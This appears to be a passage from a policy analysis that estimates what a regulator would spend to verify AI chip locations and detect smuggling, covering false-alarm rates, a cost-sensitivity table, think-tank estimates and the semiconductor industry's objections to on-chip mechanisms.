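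The regulator does not have to explain every silent chip. Georgetown's Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that enforcement broadly aims to detect and disrupt large smuggling rings, and that preventing all smuggling would be impossible. A large theft would silence many chips at once and for good, which faults rarely do. At the rate in Meta's Llama 3 data, a site with 10,000 GPUs would have about three GPU faults a day, and 20 unrelated faults on the same day would practically never happen. A power failure can silence a rack of 72 GPUs at once, but the GPUs usually come back within hours. Investigators could therefore start with large groups of chips that stay silent.

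Someone who stole one chip a day would stay below any such threshold, but would still have to explain why 365 chips a year never came back from repair.

Outdated ownership records would also cause false alarms. Suppose owners move 5% of the fleet to another site each year, which is about 6,800 chips a day, and forget to update the register for one in ten. Location checks would then flag 680 legitimately moved chips a day, about as many as the faults left after 95% matching. Late reference values could cause a much larger burst of alarms. If 1% of the fleet installed new firmware before the approved hashes arrived, 500,000 chips would fail their next check. Since they would all fail for the same reason, software that groups failures by firmware version could present them as a single case.

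Some cases will end in a site visit. If the regulator inspected 1,000 sites a year at an assumed $10,000 each, it would spend $10 million a year, more than the cost of running the verifier.

### Which assumption moves the total most

Each row of the next table changes one assumption in the main case, which starts at $6.4 million.

| Change | New yearly total |
|---|---|
| Keep only a 200-byte result from each report | $5.4 million |
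| Remove the tenfold computing allowance | $6.1 million |
| Double the number of chips | $7.8 million |
| Double the number of engineers | $11.4 million |
| Keep whole post-quantum reports | $16.7 million |
| Collect reports every minute | $89 million |
| Have a person check every silent chip | $120 million |

The tenfold computing allowance is the roughest guess in the technical estimates, but removing it would save only about $270,000. The estimate of 20 minutes per case matters much more. If each case took an hour, checking all of them by hand would cost about $340 million a year. If 95% were matched automatically, spending an hour on each remaining case would raise the total from about $12 million to $23 million.

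Even the larger figures are small compared with the price of the chips. Google's TPU v7 has an estimated price of $12,000, and 50 million chips at that price cost $600 billion. Nvidia's GPUs cost more. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts the hardware cost of xAI's Colossus at $7 billion for 200,000 chips in March 2025, or $35,000 per chip including the equipment around it. At $12,000 per chip, a bill of $120 million a year is 0.02% of the fleet's purchase price, or 0.1% over five years. For 100 million chips reporting every minute, the $178 million running cost is about 0.015% of the purchase price.

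Those percentages would reassure a legislator who planned to charge chip owners a fee, but an agency paying for the checks itself would compare the bill with its own budget. Congress gave BIS $191 million for the 2024 fiscal year. Checking every silent chip by hand would take more than half of a budget that size. With 95% of cases matched, the whole service would take about 6%.

### What others expect location checks to cost

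Published cost estimates cover location pings, the timed signals that show roughly where a chip is. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) estimated in 2024 that a software-only version would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial".

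CSET's researchers compared pings with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, modelling what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would be expected to find. Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. The result therefore doesn't depend on one particular choice of numbers, though every scenario relies on the same model.

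This is probably because an inspector has to travel to each site, while a server can time more chips at little extra cost. CSET also finds that pings scale better as the number of chips grows. But it recommends physical inspections to follow up leads from pings, so the budget for a working system would have to cover both.

Timing servers are the main equipment a location system needs beyond what an ordinary verifier uses. CSET puts the number at 39 to 500, according to the R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026). The number depends largely on geography, because the servers have to be fairly close to the chips. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so every 100 kilometres between chip and server adds a millisecond to the round trip. Locating a chip to within 20 miles means measuring that trip to within about a third of a millisecond,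 and delays on a long internet route can easily exceed that.

The computing load is light. Suppose each chip in the main case is timed by three servers once an hour. The servers would receive about 41,700 signed replies a second in total, or about 1,070 each if the load were spread evenly over 39 servers. Checking the signatures would keep roughly 70% of one core busy on each server at the slow P-384 speed. If a secure server in rented space cost $10,000 a year, 39 would cost $390,000 a year and 500 would cost $5 million.

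IAPS's figure is much lower than the totals here mainly because it covers less. One million dollars pays for four engineers for one year at the rate assumed above, so it cannot include investigators or a team on duty at all hours for several years. It is a plausible price for adding software to existing chips and running a modest set of servers.

CSET proposes a larger system, in which one body is responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several sales, and a third party certified by BIS runs the servers. It also prefers a more secure way of signing. According to the R Street Institute, signing in ordinary software is cheapest and least secure, while signing in new hardware is most secure but cannot cover chips already in use. CSET recommends firmware as the middle course, which requires manufacturers to write, test and distribute an update.

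The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes the plan, thinks the debate has ignored the security risks. It argues that the timing servers would create a network path to every tracked chip, and that adding location functions to a chip's protected area could expose the data that area protects. It also expects attackers to flood the servers with traffic or manipulate signal delays. Pings put the protected area at greater risk than plain firmware reports do, because the driver can forward those reports without giving the regulator a connection to the chip. The cost of a ping system should include security testing, which is missing from both IAPS's figure and the totals here.

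### The industry's objection

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, said it could not support blanket requirements for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". Its statement (SIA, 2026) also called the security features in the Chip Security Act complex and costly, and warned that rushing them into law could undermine global trust in American chips. The association and TechNet, another industry body, asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

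Location checks are no longer entirely untested. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) mentions a demonstration of delay-based checks on Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia says its Fleet Intelligence tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Neither is a test against determined smugglers. Voltgrid News notes that nobody outside Nvidia has checked the 100,000 figure, and reports a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be somewhere it is allowed to be.

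Nvidia may also be more confident in private than its trade association is in public. Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the Act, said that when he asked the company's representatives about the Act's measures in technical discussions, they told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's summary of an interview with MIT Technology Review. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. As a co-sponsor, Foster has an interest in the measures being seen as feasible. The Act would also accept site inspections or a company's own assurances, so Nvidia could agree that it can implement the measures without agreeing that secure location pings are possible.

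The cost estimates show that a regulator could afford the servers that receive the reports. They don't settle this dispute, because SIA objects to mechanisms on the chip, and the estimates don't show that the chips' security would hold or that manufacturers can update older models. Pings also cannot show who is using a chip, as Voltgrid News points out, so a banned customer could rent one remotely while the chip stayed where the regulator expected it to be.

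SIA worries about trust partly because losing it could reduce sales. If a mandate led foreign buyers to cancel orders for 14,000 chips at $12,000 each, American designers would lose $168 million in revenue. That is more than the regulator would spend in a year in the main case with a person checking every silent chip.
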